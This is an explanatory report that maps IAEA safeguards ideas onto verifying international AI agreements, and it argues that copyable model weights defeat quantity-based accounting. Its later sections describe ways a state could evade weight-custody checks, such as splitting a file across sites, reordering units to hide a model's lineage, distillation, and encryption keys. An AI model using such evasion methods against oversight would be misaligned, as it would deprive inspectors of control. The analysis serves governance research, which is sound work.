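# Significant quantities and timeliness goals for AI models that can be copied

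## What the nuclear goals measure and what an AI model is

Nuclear safeguards are the inspections, measurements and checks of records through which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that states keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons. The agency plans this work around the amount of material from which a state might make one bomb and the time within which inspectors should notice that such an amount is missing. Some proposals for international agreements on AI would send inspectors into the data centres that hold powerful models. Those inspectors would likewise need to know what amount of an AI model is too much to lose and how soon they must notice a loss.

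### The nuclear terms

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. Each state declares what it holds, and inspectors check the declaration. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) divides the inspection goal for a facility into a quantity component and a timeliness component, which depend on a few defined terms.

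The IAEA defines a significant quantity (SQ) as roughly the amount of nuclear material at which inspectors can no longer rule out that a state could build a bomb from it. For plutonium, it is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235, it is 25 kg of that isotope, so a stock enriched to exactly 20% reaches one SQ at 125 kg of uranium metal. The figures allow for material that a bomb-maker would unavoidably lose in processing, and the IAEA warns in its glossary against confusing them with critical masses, the smallest amounts that sustain a chain reaction. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an earlier proposal to cut the plutonium and highly enriched uranium values by a factor of about eight.

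Conversion time is the time a state would need to turn a given form of material into the metal parts of a bomb. The estimate is 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form. It assumes the state has already built every plant it needs, tested the processes (perhaps with dummy parts made of a substitute material) and finished the non-nuclear components of the device. It excludes the time to transport the material to the plant and to assemble the device.

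The IAEA has slightly changed its definition of detection time. In the 2001 edition of its glossary, it defined detection time as the longest period that may pass between a diversion and its discovery, and wanted this to roughly match the conversion time. In the 2022 edition, detection time is an estimate of the time available to detect a step in an "acquisition path", the series of steps that leads to bomb-ready metal. One such path starts with removing declared spent fuel, continues with secret reprocessing at a declared plant and ends with making plutonium metal at a hidden site. Under the newer definition, discovery can come at any of these steps. This could matter a good deal for AI, because copying a file may leave fewer traces than the computers that later run it.

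The timeliness goal is the target detection time for a category of material, and it determines how often inspectors visit. The 2001 edition gives three values: one month for plutonium separated from spent fuel and for highly enriched uranium that has not been irradiated in a reactor, three months for plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent fuel, and one year for material that needs further enrichment or irradiation before it can be used in a bomb. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) explains that the state may own secret plants that could process whatever it takes, so the goal has to reflect how fast those plants could work. The agency may relax the goals for a state in which it has found no sign of undeclared material or activities.

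| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium; 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxide or another unirradiated compound | as above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in spent fuel | as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20% enrichment | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

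The last two columns match only loosely for the fastest conversions, where a month is three or four times the conversion time from metal.

Detection probability is the chance that inspectors will detect a diversion of a stated size within a stated period. It combines the chance that they select a tampered item with the chance that their instruments detect the tampering. The IAEA commonly plans its sampling for detection probabilities of 20% (low), 50% (medium) or 90% (high).

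A small example shows how this depends on the SQ. Suppose a store holds 100 sealed cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each. A state that wants 8 kg must empty four of them. If inspectors measure n cans at random, with instruments that never err, the chance that they miss all four is

(100 − n)(99 − n)(98 − n)(97 − n) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98 × 97).

Inspectors must measure 44 cans for a 90% chance of catching the diversion, but only six for a 20% chance. If the SQ were lowered to 1 kg, as the critics' factor of eight would do, the state would need to open only one can, and inspectors would have to measure 90 of the 100 to keep a 90% chance of catching it. The choice of quantity therefore determines the workload, and with it the cost and intrusiveness of the whole system.

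A state can divert a significant quantity all at once (abrupt diversion) or in small amounts that add up to one (protracted diversion). Inspectors use the periodic visits tied to the timeliness goal to look for abrupt diversion. To detect protracted diversion, they rely mainly on the material balance, which checks that opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments, equals closing stock. This check works only if whatever leaves a store is no longer in it.

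### Weights, training and copies

The AI models behind today's chatbots and software agents consist mostly of long lists of numbers, called weights or parameters. The rest is a comparatively small amount of code to run them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the number of weights at hundreds of billions to trillions.

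To run a language model, a computer turns the user's text into numbers, combines them with the model's weights in successive layers of arithmetic, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. It picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Engineers call this inference. Inference reads the weights without changing them, so the same weights file can serve one person or many millions.

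Training sets the weights. The developer starts with roughly random values, has the model predict the next fragment in an enormous body of text, measures the error, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The developer repeats this over trillions of fragments, and usually then trains the model further on tasks, to produce the final weights. No human writes these numbers, and nobody can tell what a model is able to do by inspecting them.

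The usual measure of training effort is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one elementary arithmetic step on a chip. Scher and colleagues give about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, and note that developing frontier models takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Training produces a file, and anyone who obtains that file does not need to repeat the training.

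A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive that weighs less than a telephone. The size depends on how precisely the developer stores each parameter. The same model takes up two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, or half a terabyte at half a byte, which usually lowers its quality somewhat. One terabyte is a reasonable middle value for a large model, though leading companies rarely publish the real figures.

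A copy of this file is exact, because each byte is a whole number between 0 and 255 and the computer writes the same number again. Anyone with access to both files can confirm that they match in every byte by calculating a short digital fingerprint of each. Copies of copies are equally exact, so the allowance for processing losses that the IAEA builds into its 8 kg has no counterpart here. Copying also leaves the original in place. The data centre continues to serve its customers from the same weights, and an inspector who counts the files afterwards finds none missing, so a material balance cannot detect the loss.

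*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists among the standard criticisms of comparing AI to nuclear energy that AI is intangible software, whereas nuclear material is physical. It concedes that this may be true of a trained model but not of its development, which needs hugely expensive equipment and energy. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* similarly distinguishes data and algorithms, which are easy to copy and share, from physical computing hardware, which inspectors can detect, count and restrict. These are fair arguments for inspecting chips, but they leave open what inspectors should do about a model that already exists.

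### A state's own copy and a thief's copy

For AI, "diversion" covers two different events. In one, a state copies a model it has declared and sends the copy to an undeclared site. In the other, a foreign intelligence service, a criminal group, or an employee working for either steals the model from its owner.

IAEA safeguards address the first. Under the comprehensive agreements that most states have signed, diversion means the removal of nuclear material from peaceful activities for the manufacture of nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown", and the suspected party is the state. The agency's list of concealment methods reflects this. It includes falsifying records, replacing real fuel elements with dummies, borrowing material from another plant for the duration of an inspection, and obstructing inspectors. Most of these are methods that someone running the facility would use. Protecting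 material against thieves is chiefly the state's job, and a separate set of international guidelines covers physical protection.

Writing on the security of model weights is mostly about theft. It recommends computer security measures such as access controls, staff monitoring and limits on outgoing data, which are designed for an operator who wants them to work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) addresses the case where the operator does not. It treats well-resourced states as the likely violators and asks how the United States and China could each check on the other. It also discusses strong security around weights, partly as a way for the United States to keep its lead without an agreement.

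Every number depends on whether the model is stolen or diverted by the state that owns it. A victim of theft will hand over its logs and may raise the alarm, but a state that diverts its own model controls the logs, the building and the staff, so an inspector must assume that the state could use any of them to deceive. The IAEA's conversion times are also based on the assumption that everything except the material is ready. That is reasonable for a state that already runs the model at one site and has engineers who know it well, but a thief may first have to find chips, working code and expertise.

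The thief and the state also gain different things. The thief gets a model it did not have, while the state, which already held the model lawfully, gets a copy that nobody monitors. With plutonium, one accounting system helps against both, because missing material shows up in the accounts whoever took it. No single accounting system does the same for weights, and a government caught with an unexplained copy abroad could always blame hackers.

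### Agreements that would need such numbers

Two kinds of agreement would call for quantities and deadlines of this sort. The first caps training. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. This hardware limit is the figure in the proposal that most resembles a significant quantity. Weights also matter because the agreement would let people keep using existing models, and a hidden copy of a strong one could give its holder a head start that no cap on new training would remove.

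The second kind of rule, on custody, allows certain models to exist only in certain places. Scher and Thiergart consider it promising to use strong security to keep weights from leaving a data centre and to monitor that data centre closely, since otherwise nobody can be sure of seeing every running copy. Under such a rule, the safeguarded item is the file of weights itself. The rule's drafters would have to specify how much of a model can leak before the rule has failed, and how quickly inspectors must detect the leak.

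No international agreement in force in early December 2026 sets significant quantities or timeliness goals for AI models, and recent diplomacy has been limited to general principles. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen in November that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, but neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). On 30 November the British Prime Minister's Office called on nations to support the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems (2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Chatham House, 2026) says Britain could still help to secure global guardrails, provided that the United States and China take part. Verification between those two countries is still a research topic, and *US-China Verification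 of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) explores its possibilities and limits.

The research proposals are more specific, but almost always about computation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) finds that most would regulate models trained with more than a set amount of compute. The campaign group PauseAI also includes the number of parameters in its threshold, which comes closer to measuring the model itself, but other authors prefer training compute because it is easier to monitor. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the enforcement measures in eight proposals into categories. These include on-site inspectors, chip registries, satellite surveillance and whistleblower protection, but not an inventory of weights.

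*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses rules for "large-scale" computing but deliberately does not define the term precisely, because a number "could misleadingly suggest that a specific quantity is known to be especially significant".

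## Where the nuclear numbers come from and how well they hold

The IAEA ran the same risk in the 1970s and set numbers anyway. Its model agreement for safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives the objective as the timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material, but doesn't define "timely" or "significant". A panel of outside experts, the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), had the job of defining both terms. The panel also helped the IAEA decide how to evaluate inspectors' reports, which the IAEA began to summarise for its governing board in 1977.

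SAGSI submitted its figures that same year. According to Thomas Cochran's 2005 paper, *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the group described them as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, and the agency accepted them on those terms. A year later, in *Studies of Technical Criteria for the Application of IAEA Safeguards*, IAEA staff members Shea, Tolchenkov and Hough (1978) described a system of technical criteria that was still under development. In an early-1980s account of safeguards, the IAEA acknowledged that the choice of values had to depend on policy as well as physics and engineering. It meant to use them until it had developed better ones, and its 2022 glossary lists the same significant quantities.

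### From one bomb to an inspection schedule

The IAEA's reasoning starts from what a government would need to make a nuclear explosive, which is kilograms of material. Guards who protect plutonium against terrorists have to worry about smaller amounts, because plutonium is highly toxic. The agency took its figures from a 1967 United Nations report, which estimated that one device needs 8 kg of nearly pure plutonium-239 or 25 kg of uranium that is more than 90–95% uranium-235. The agency then applied the same weights to a much wider range of material, including almost all plutonium and any uranium enriched to 20% or more. For uranium below 20% enrichment, it chose 75 kg of uranium-235, roughly the amount in 10 tonnes of natural uranium.

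Counting in single bombs was partly a political choice. The IAEA noted that one missing significant quantity could have serious repercussions in one country and much milder ones in another, and would hardly matter in a state that already had nuclear weapons. The United States and China both have powerful models, so an AI agreement between them would be closer to the case of a state that already has nuclear weapons.

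The form of the material then determines the conversion time. The IAEA gives these estimates, which have not changed since at least 2001:

| Starting material | Main work remaining | Time to finished metal parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233, as metal | Shape the parts | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of these, such as oxides or plutonium nitrate | Turn into metal, then shape | 1–3 weeks, usually nearer 1 |
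| Unirradiated mixtures, such as fuel that combines plutonium and uranium oxides; scrap and impure compounds | Purify, turn into metal, then shape | 1–3 weeks, usually nearer 3 |
| Any of these in irradiated fuel | Extract from the fuel, then as above | 1–3 months |
| Uranium below 20% enrichment; thorium | Enrich or irradiate, then as above | 3–12 months |

On SAGSI's advice, the agency set detection times of the same order of magnitude as the conversion times, meaning one to three times as long. The later goal of one month for plutonium metal is at the outer edge of this range, since it is three times a conversion time of ten days. The detection time determines how often inspectors need to visit.

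The conversion times are based on a worst case in which the state has everything ready except the material, and they exclude transport and assembly. Both choices make the times shorter than a real programme would probably need. A state without a plant to extract plutonium from spent fuel would first have to build one, and Cochran cites an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study that estimated four to six months for a small, crude one.

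For a state that is ready, the shortest estimate looks about right. Cochran checked it against the uranium bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima. He estimates that the country had not produced enough enriched uranium for it before 14 July 1945. The metal took about two days to reach Los Alamos, and the last finished parts left by air on 26 July, so he concludes that Los Alamos made them in nine days or less. The flight to the Pacific took another two days, which the IAEA's definition would exclude.

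### How many items to check

Once inspectors have a quantity and a schedule, they must decide how much to measure on each visit. Suppose a store holds N sealed items with x kilograms of plutonium in each, and the significant quantity is M. A state that empties whole items has to empty M/x of them. If inspectors check n items at random, each emptied item has a chance of about 1 − n/N of escaping the check, and the chance that they all escape is about (1 − n/N) raised to the power M/x. The agency decides what chance of missing the diversion it will accept, and calls this β. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

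n = N(1 − β^(x/M)).

For 400 items of 2 kg each, with M at 8 kg and β at 0.1 (a 90% chance of detection), the exponent is 2/8, or one quarter. The fourth root of 0.1 is about 0.562, so n is 400 × (1 − 0.562), or just over 175, which the IAEA rounds up to 176. The formula is an approximation, and an exact calculation shows that 175 would be enough. The agency also rounds M/x up when it is not a whole number, because it represents the number of items a state would have to empty.

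The share of the stock that must be checked, about 44%, is the same for a store of any size. A store with 4,000 such items would need about 1,750 checks, even though a state could still get its 8 kg by emptying only four cans. Large stocks therefore take a lot of work to verify, even when nobody has touched them.

The formula also assumes that the state takes everything from the items it opens and that the instruments make no errors. A more careful state could take 20 g from each of the 400 items, also 8 kg in total. Every item would then be short by only 1%, and a quick radiation check would probably not detect the loss. The IAEA therefore divides the sample among several methods. Some can only detect that a can is empty or nearly empty, while slower, more precise ones can detect a small shortfall.

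### Whether 8 kg is too much

Cochran and Paine (1995), in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, called the agency's quantities technically indefensible. They were writing for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained 6.1 kg of plutonium, and they report that the United States tested a device with only 1 to 2 kg in 1951. They proposed an eightfold cut, to 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of uranium-235. They also argued that the threshold should be well below the amount needed for a bomb, because a state can collect material from several sites. They objected to the allowance for processing losses because a bomb-maker can recover much of what is lost.

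In the reprinted replies, IAEA officials conceded more on the physics than on the policy. David Kyd, an agency spokesman, said the IAEA had known for some time that its estimates were too high. "We are in the hands of our member states," he said. He thought lower thresholds could easily double the $68 million a year the agency then spent on inspections. Bruno Pellaud, the head of the safeguards department, wrote that repeated reviews had not found enough reason to change the values, once the agency had also considered the costs and the availability of weapons technology. He also wrote that inspectors have some chance of detecting a diversion of any size, so there is no sharp line at 8 kg.

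Other experts were divided. The physicist Richard Garwin favoured lowering the plutonium figure to 4 kg or somewhat less. Carson Mark, who had led weapons design at Los Alamos, doubted that terrorist groups could match skilled designers' ability to use small amounts, and thought a lower standard would be a mistake. Marilyn Meigs, of the American subsidiary of British Nuclear Fuels, said the proposal's hidden aim was to shut down the industry that extracts plutonium from spent fuel, because no company could afford to refit its plants to measure such small quantities.

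Mark's objection does little for the 8 kg figure, because safeguards are about governments, and many governments can hire skilled designers. The better defence is cost. For the same store of 400 cans, the sampling formula gives the following workloads:

| Significant quantity | 20% chance of detection | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 kg (IAEA) | 22 cans | 64 cans | 176 cans |
| 4 kg (Garwin) | 43 cans | 118 cans | 274 cans |
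| 1 kg (NRDC) | 80 cans | 200 cans | 360 cans |

The sampling figures also illustrate Pellaud's point that there is no sharp line. Inspectors who check 176 cans have a 90% chance of catching the loss of four and still a 44% chance of catching the loss of one. If the agency adopted 1 kg as the significant quantity and changed nothing else, its inspectors would detect as much as before, but it would have to report a 44% chance of detection instead of 90%.

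NRDC's case is stronger for plants where measurement uncertainty builds up. Cochran and Paine describe a fuel factory in which about 15 kg of plutonium a year gets stuck in the equipment, and the operator can measure this residue only to within 10%. After five years the uncertainty is 7.5 kg. The IAEA would become concerned only then if the threshold were 8 kg, but with a 1 kg threshold it would have to ask for a shutdown and clean-out within the first year.

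### Whether a month is soon enough

Cochran accepted 7 to 10 days as a fair estimate of the conversion time for metal, but was puzzled that the agency set its timeliness goal at a month. A state that took plutonium metal just after a monthly visit could finish its bomb parts about three weeks before the next one. He proposed setting every goal at the lower end of the conversion time. He also shortened some of the conversion times. For example, if a state already runs a plant that extracts plutonium, he would treat its spent fuel like separated plutonium, because the state could secretly divert some of the plant's output.

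The IAEA had explained two decades earlier why its timeliness goal could not simply match the conversion time. Taking a full inventory of a processing plant means stopping production, cleaning out the equipment and putting the material into a form inspectors can measure. This often takes longer than the conversion time of 7 to 10 days, so a plant inventoried that often would never produce anything. Four inventories a year were the practical limit, and most operators would accept only one or two. Between inventories the agency relied on seals, cameras, partial inventories and, at some larger plants, inspectors who were always present. Its goal for plutonium and highly enriched uranium was two to three weeks at the time and had become a month by 2001.

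Cochran also argued that even the shorter times leave too little room for diplomacy, and this objection is harder to answer. The agency's staff could not finish a report to its Board of Governors within 7 to 10 days, let alone get the matter to the UN Security Council. More frequent inspections do not solve this, because the state can finish the weapon parts before other governments have agreed on a response. Cochran concluded that states without nuclear weapons should not be allowed to have a significant quantity of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, or the plants that make them, because no inspection schedule could make these materials safe. The drafters of an AI agreement could also choose to ban what inspections cannot make safe.

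The agency's best answer is deterrence. A state that expects to be caught soon may decide not to try, even if the inspectors would come too late to stop it. The IAEA also thought a state was unlikely to remove a large amount of nuclear material suddenly, because it would know that the next inventory would expose it, and because it could instead leave the treaty legally on three months' notice. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on the penalties a state would face after being caught, and the IAEA admitted that it could not be certain what penalties other countries would impose.

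The agency has also struggled to do the inspections it planned. In 1981 it carried out only about 54% of the routine inspection work it had agreed with states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, up from 39% in 1979. Cochran noted in 2005 that limited resources and resistance from member countries still kept inspections less frequent than the goals required.

### Measurement error at large plants

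Plutonium is harder to check in the tanks and pipes of a reprocessing plant, which extracts it from spent fuel, than in sealed cans. In the early 1980s the IAEA put measurement uncertainty at plants that handle loose material at about 1% of the amount measured. Cochran puts the gap between recorded and measured amounts at reprocessing plants at 0.5 to 1% of throughput. A pilot plant that takes in 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year handles about 800 kg of plutonium, so the gap is 4 to 8 kg a year, or half to one significant quantity. At a commercial plant ten times the size, it is five to ten significant quantities a year. Cochran concluded that a state with such a plant could take enough plutonium for a bomb in about a month without being detected.

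To estimate roughly how this affects the detection probability, suppose the error in the pilot plant's annual balance follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8 kg, and inspectors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. They can then raise the alarm only when more than about 13 kg seems to be missing. If the state has taken 8 kg, they will detect it about a quarter of the time. The chance of detection reaches 90% only if the state takes about 23 kg, nearly three significant quantities. At the commercial plant, with the same 1% error, that amount rises to about 230 kg.

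The IAEA relaxed the goal where it could not meet it. At a few plants that processed low-enriched uranium, it aimed to detect the loss of up to five significant quantities instead of one. It argued that a state would still need to enrich this uranium further or irradiate it in a reactor, which would give inspectors other chances to notice. It also relied more on cameras and seals, but said it had no satisfactory way to calculate how much these added to the chance of detection. It could therefore calculate a probability of detection only for material accounting, which does not work for a file that can be copied.

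A state could also take less than one significant quantity from each of many plants. The IAEA thought this would not appeal to a state, because many operators and their staff would have to cooperate. It added that guarding against it would require inspections too intrusive for any government to accept. NRDC, however, cited the same possibility to argue for lower thresholds.

### Targets for each state

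The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991 also showed that regular visits to declared plants reveal little about undeclared ones. That year the IAEA introduced its Safeguards Criteria, which set the same rules for every state on how often and how thoroughly inspectors should check each type of facility. Larrimore, who helped write the criteria as an IAEA official, defends them in *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective* but concedes that they were enough only for states that meant to keep their promises.

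Starting in 1997, states could sign an Additional Protocol that gave inspectors more information and wider access. If the agency then found no sign of undeclared material or activities in a state, it extended the goal for spent fuel at reactors from three months to a year, because it assumed it would probably notice secret preparations to extract the plutonium. According to Larrimore, this was the only change to the timeliness goals in 40 years, although the agency's own figure for separated plutonium had increased from 2–3 weeks to one month.

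The agency now designs its inspections for each state as a whole, an approach it calls the state-level concept. After member states asked for an explanation in 2013, the IAEA published its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). Analysts first identify the technically plausible routes a state could take to obtain one significant quantity, without judging whether it wants to. They then consider six factors, including the state's nuclear industry, the type of agreement it has signed and how well it cooperates. Finally, they set a target for each route, such as a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period.

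The 2022 definition of detection time, which covers every step on a route, reflects this approach. In 2001 the IAEA still applied the worst-case assumptions to any state it had not yet cleared of undeclared activities. The safeguards concepts chapter of the 2022 glossary no longer has an entry for the one-month, three-month and one-year goals. The conversion times remain, and the agency still uses them to plan inspections under the older criteria, which apply mainly in states that do not yet have their own approach.

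This addresses the complaint that the worst case is unrealistic for most countries. It doesn't address the size of the significant quantity, which is still the end point of every route. It also makes the system harder to judge from outside, because each state's plan is an internal document. Larrimore asks how the agency should decide how often to look for undeclared activities, and whether it has a legal basis for setting deadlines for finding them. Conversion times can't determine the schedule for finding a plant the agency doesn't know about.

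### What the numbers are good for

Despite these faults, the numbers let the agency plan its work consistently across hundreds of sites and let member states see how much of it was done. *A Return to Transparent Safeguards Reporting* (2017), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, gives the results for 2000. That year, 276 facilities under IAEA safeguards had plutonium or uranium that a state could use in a bomb without further enrichment or irradiation. The agency fully met the quantity goal at 88% of them and the timeliness goal at 85%. It also defined partial success, which for timeliness included carrying out the required checks in more than 70% of the inspection intervals. A missed goal was not evidence of diversion, but the agency had to find out the reason and ask the state to correct the problem. By 2015 the agency's annual report no longer included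 such figures, and FDD complains that this makes it hard to connect what inspectors do with what the agency concludes.

Inspectors also use the significant quantity to judge whether a discrepancy is serious. Under the 2001 glossary, if the records and the measurements differ by one significant quantity or more, the IAEA treats this as a possible anomaly. It cannot count its inspection goal for that facility as fully met unless it resolves the matter in time.

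## Why copying defeats a quantity goal, and what could replace it

The IAEA can apply that rule only because it can calculate how much material is missing. It divides nuclear sites into areas that keep their own accounts. The operator measures the stock in each area at the start and end of a period, and records everything that enters or leaves in between. The IAEA then calculates

unaccounted = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

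The first three terms give the book stock, the amount that should be there according to the records. The closing stock is the amount that the operator measures and inspectors verify.

### The balance for plutonium and for a file

Suppose a storage site starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 60 kg and ships 50 kg. Its records show a stock of 210 kg. If someone has secretly taken 8 kg, the measured stock is only 202 kg, and the formula gives 8 kg unaccounted for.

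Suppose a data centre starts the year with three copies of the trillion-parameter model, receives one and sends one to another approved site. During the year, an engineer copies the one-terabyte file to a portable drive and takes it home.

| | Plutonium, no theft | Plutonium, 8 kg stolen | Model, no illicit copy | Model, one illicit copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 200 kg | 200 kg | 3 | 3 |
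| + receipts | 60 kg | 60 kg | 1 | 1 |
| − shipments | 50 kg | 50 kg | 1 | 1 |
| − closing stock | 210 kg | 202 kg | 3 | 3 |
| Unaccounted | 0 | 8 kg | 0 | 0 |

Making the copy and carrying it out change the stock by equal and opposite amounts. Even if the accounts included both changes, the balance would be 3 + (1 + 1) − (1 + 1) − 3, which is still zero. Inspectors could compare the fingerprint of every remaining copy with the original and find nothing wrong. Checking every copy in the data centre therefore gives no chance of detection, whereas measuring 44 of the 100 cans in the earlier example gave a 90% chance.

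Better measurement would not help detect a stolen copy. The IAEA expects a balance of exactly zero where operators count whole items, and a small non-zero balance where they process material in bulk. Files are like whole items, and a computer can check them without error. A data centre could therefore keep better accounts than any plutonium plant, but they would still miss the theft because the original file would remain in place. The accounts would reveal only other problems, such as a deleted copy, a dummy file, or an extra copy on a server inside the site.

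Nuclear accounting can cover material produced on site. Reactors make plutonium, which the IAEA includes in the balance as "nuclear production", and inspectors can check the amount against operating records, such as the heat the reactor produced over the period. But copying a file needs no large plant and produces no such heat. Servers also copy weights legitimately whenever they load the model into the memory of more chips, so a record of every copy would include many legitimate ones.

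Checks on shipments have the same weakness. If a sender declares 100 kg and the recipient measures 95 kg, the IAEA records a difference of 5 kg. But a file that someone copied on the way still arrives complete, so the same check would show no difference.

The agency also uses cameras and seals, but inspectors resolve any doubts these raise by measuring the material again. A broken seal, for example, does not prove theft, but a new measurement can show whether material is missing. Checking model weights again cannot show whether they were copied. If a seal on a server was broken for an hour, inspectors may find every known copy intact and still not know whether someone made another. An AI agreement would therefore have to specify in advance when unexplained access counts as a loss.

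### One copy is enough

The amount of plutonium a state has still matters after the first significant quantity. A state with 80 kg can make about ten times as many bombs as a state with 8 kg. Someone with one copy of a model can make another thousand for the price of a thousand terabytes of storage, but the extra copies add almost nothing to what that person can do, because the number of chips limits how many copies they can run.

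Further copies create new dangers if they reach another government or a criminal group, and backups in several places make a stolen model harder to destroy. But once the first copy is out of its owner's control, inspectors have no way to count the rest.

Copying makes detection harder. A state that wants ten bombs must divert ten times as much plutonium as for one, which gives inspectors more chances to notice. Even a state with a large secret AI programme needs to copy the model only once, and can do so at any data centre that holds it. In the sampling formula, each site is like a can containing a full significant quantity, so inspectors must watch 90% of the sites continuously for a 90% chance of detection. This supports Scher and Thiergart's proposal to confine weights to a few secured sites, although they warn that security good enough to stop the most capable states could take many years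 to develop.

Counting bytes instead of copies would not solve the problem. A state could assemble the whole model by taking a different tenth of the file from each of ten data centres, although each site would have leaked only 100 gigabytes. Taking the same tenth ten times would involve just as many bytes but give the state only a tenth of the model.

Encryption makes the byte count even less useful. A thief can't use an encrypted one-terabyte file without its key, which is typically 32 bytes long. If the thief already has the file, those 32 bytes are the significant quantity. A sensible unit would therefore be one complete, usable copy, including any key needed to decrypt it.

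### Counting hardware instead

Published comparisons with nuclear safeguards mostly avoid the problem of copying by counting chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares an AI chip to a centrifuge that enriches uranium, and a data centre to an enrichment plant. The trained model then corresponds to the enriched uranium. But the paper finds no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of model weights.

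The closest nuclear counterpart to model weights is a bomb design, which people can also copy freely. Sastry and colleagues cite historical research showing that a design was often not enough for a country to build a bomb. Public weights, however, would let someone with moderate expertise skip the enormous computation that training requires, which is a good reason to treat weights as more sensitive than a design. Weights are still not quite equivalent to a finished weapon, because the holder needs chips to run them, though far fewer than for training.

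*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looked for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states' nuclear programmes. One of them is the physical inventory listing, in which a site itemises its nuclear material by type, quantity, form and location. These listings feed into the material balance. Krawec's AI equivalent of the listing is a confidential list of the hardware in a data centre, including processors, memory, storage, networking equipment and cooling systems.

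Krawec rates this idea low in feasibility because it needs an international body with the power to demand such lists. She is more optimistic about voluntary reporting by developers, and most optimistic about a public database of news, research papers and company announcements. A new inspectorate would remove her objection to the hardware list, but the list would still not cover weights. Inspectors could learn from it that a data centre has 500 storage drives, but not what is on them.

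Other comparisons divide the problem similarly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats chip registries as the equivalent of material accounting, and lists the ease of copying weights as one limit of the analogy. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but have no equivalent measurement for AI capabilities. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports a more hopeful argument by the researcher Mauricio Baker that verification could become about as manageable as in the nuclear case if it focuses on chips and governments prepare the methods early.

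The closest thing to a material balance for AI is the approach in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which aims to account for all large-scale computing. In its simplest form, the calculation would be

unaccounted = available chip-hours − verified use − verified idle time.

This can work because a chip that spends an hour on a secret task cannot spend that hour on a declared one. For example, a data centre with 10,000 H100 chips provides 7.2 million chip-hours over 30 days. If inspectors verify 6.9 million hours of declared work and 0.2 million idle hours, 0.1 million hours are unaccounted for. At half the chips' maximum speed, that is enough for about 1.8 × 10²³ operations, or 18 times the level at which Scher and colleagues would require approval for a training run. A gap of just over 1% can therefore matter, as it does at a reprocessing plant.

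Such accounts could reveal secret training or a hidden copy running on declared chips, but not copying itself, which takes hardly any computation, or a copy running on chips that inspectors don't know about. An agreement that restricts where models may exist therefore still needs a unit for the models themselves.

### A complete copy of a listed model

The simplest unit is one complete copy of a model on an agreed list. The list would identify each model by its fingerprint and name the sites allowed to hold it. A matching file anywhere else would be a violation, with no need to argue about how dangerous the model is. As with the IAEA's 8 kg, the parties would make the difficult judgement once and inspectors would then apply it.

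The fingerprint is also the weak point, because changing a single weight changes it. Storing the weights less precisely would change it too. A state could also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. The list would have to cover these modified versions as well.

Inspectors could often recognise a descendant by comparing its weights with the original's, because ordinary fine-tuning changes most of them only slightly. A state could try to prevent this by reordering the units within each layer, together with their connections, which doesn't change the model's answers. A careful comparison can undo the reordering, but inspectors would need both sets of weights, and the owner might not want to give them the original.

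Distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, is harder to cover. The student's weights need not resemble the teacher's, and its file can be much smaller. A student with 10 billion parameters at one byte each takes up 10 gigabytes, a hundredth of the size of the running example. It may have most of the ability that put the teacher on the list, or very little of it, and inspectors cannot tell which by comparing the two files.

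A list also covers only the models its compilers know about. If a state trains a powerful model in secret, the rule covers none of its copies.

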